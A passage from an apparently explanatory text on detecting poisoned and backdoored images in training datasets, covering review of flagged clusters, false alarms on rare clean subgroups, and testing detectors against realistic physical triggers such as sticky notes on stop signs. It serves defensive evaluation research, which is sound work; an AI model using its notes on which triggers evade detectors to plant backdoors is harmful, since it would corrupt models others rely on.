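A flag from any of these detectors is a reason to examine an image's origin and label. Most of the flagged images may be clean, as in the confusion training results. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend that users look at a suspicious cluster before acting, and they arrange its images in a mosaic to make this easier. In their example, a user can see at a glance that a cluster labelled "speed limit" consists of stop signs with sticky notes on them. When the images are correctly labelled, the defender also has to find out who contributed them and whether an unedited original exists.

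Researchers should also measure false alarms on rare subgroups of clean images. If 200 of a dataset's 50,000 clean images show seaplanes and a detector deletes them all, the overall false-alarm rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. To notice the loss, researchers need to mark some rare groups in clean data beforehand, report the share of each group that the detector flags, and test the retrained model on new images from those groups.

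Detectors also need to be tested on a wider range of triggers. Many have been tested mainly on patches and other artificial patterns. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that the success of poisoning attacks depends heavily on the test conditions, and that existing methods may not carry over to realistic settings. Tests should also include real objects photographed under varied conditions, because Abbasi and colleagues note that the effect of these triggers depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

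A good test of a detector would use the same kind of object in two datasets. In one, the researchers would add hats to photographs of cats. In the other, the cats would have worn hats when the photographs were taken. A useful detector would flag many more of the hat pictures in the first dataset than in the second. A test with only red squares cannot measure this difference, because red squares rarely appear in ordinary photographs.
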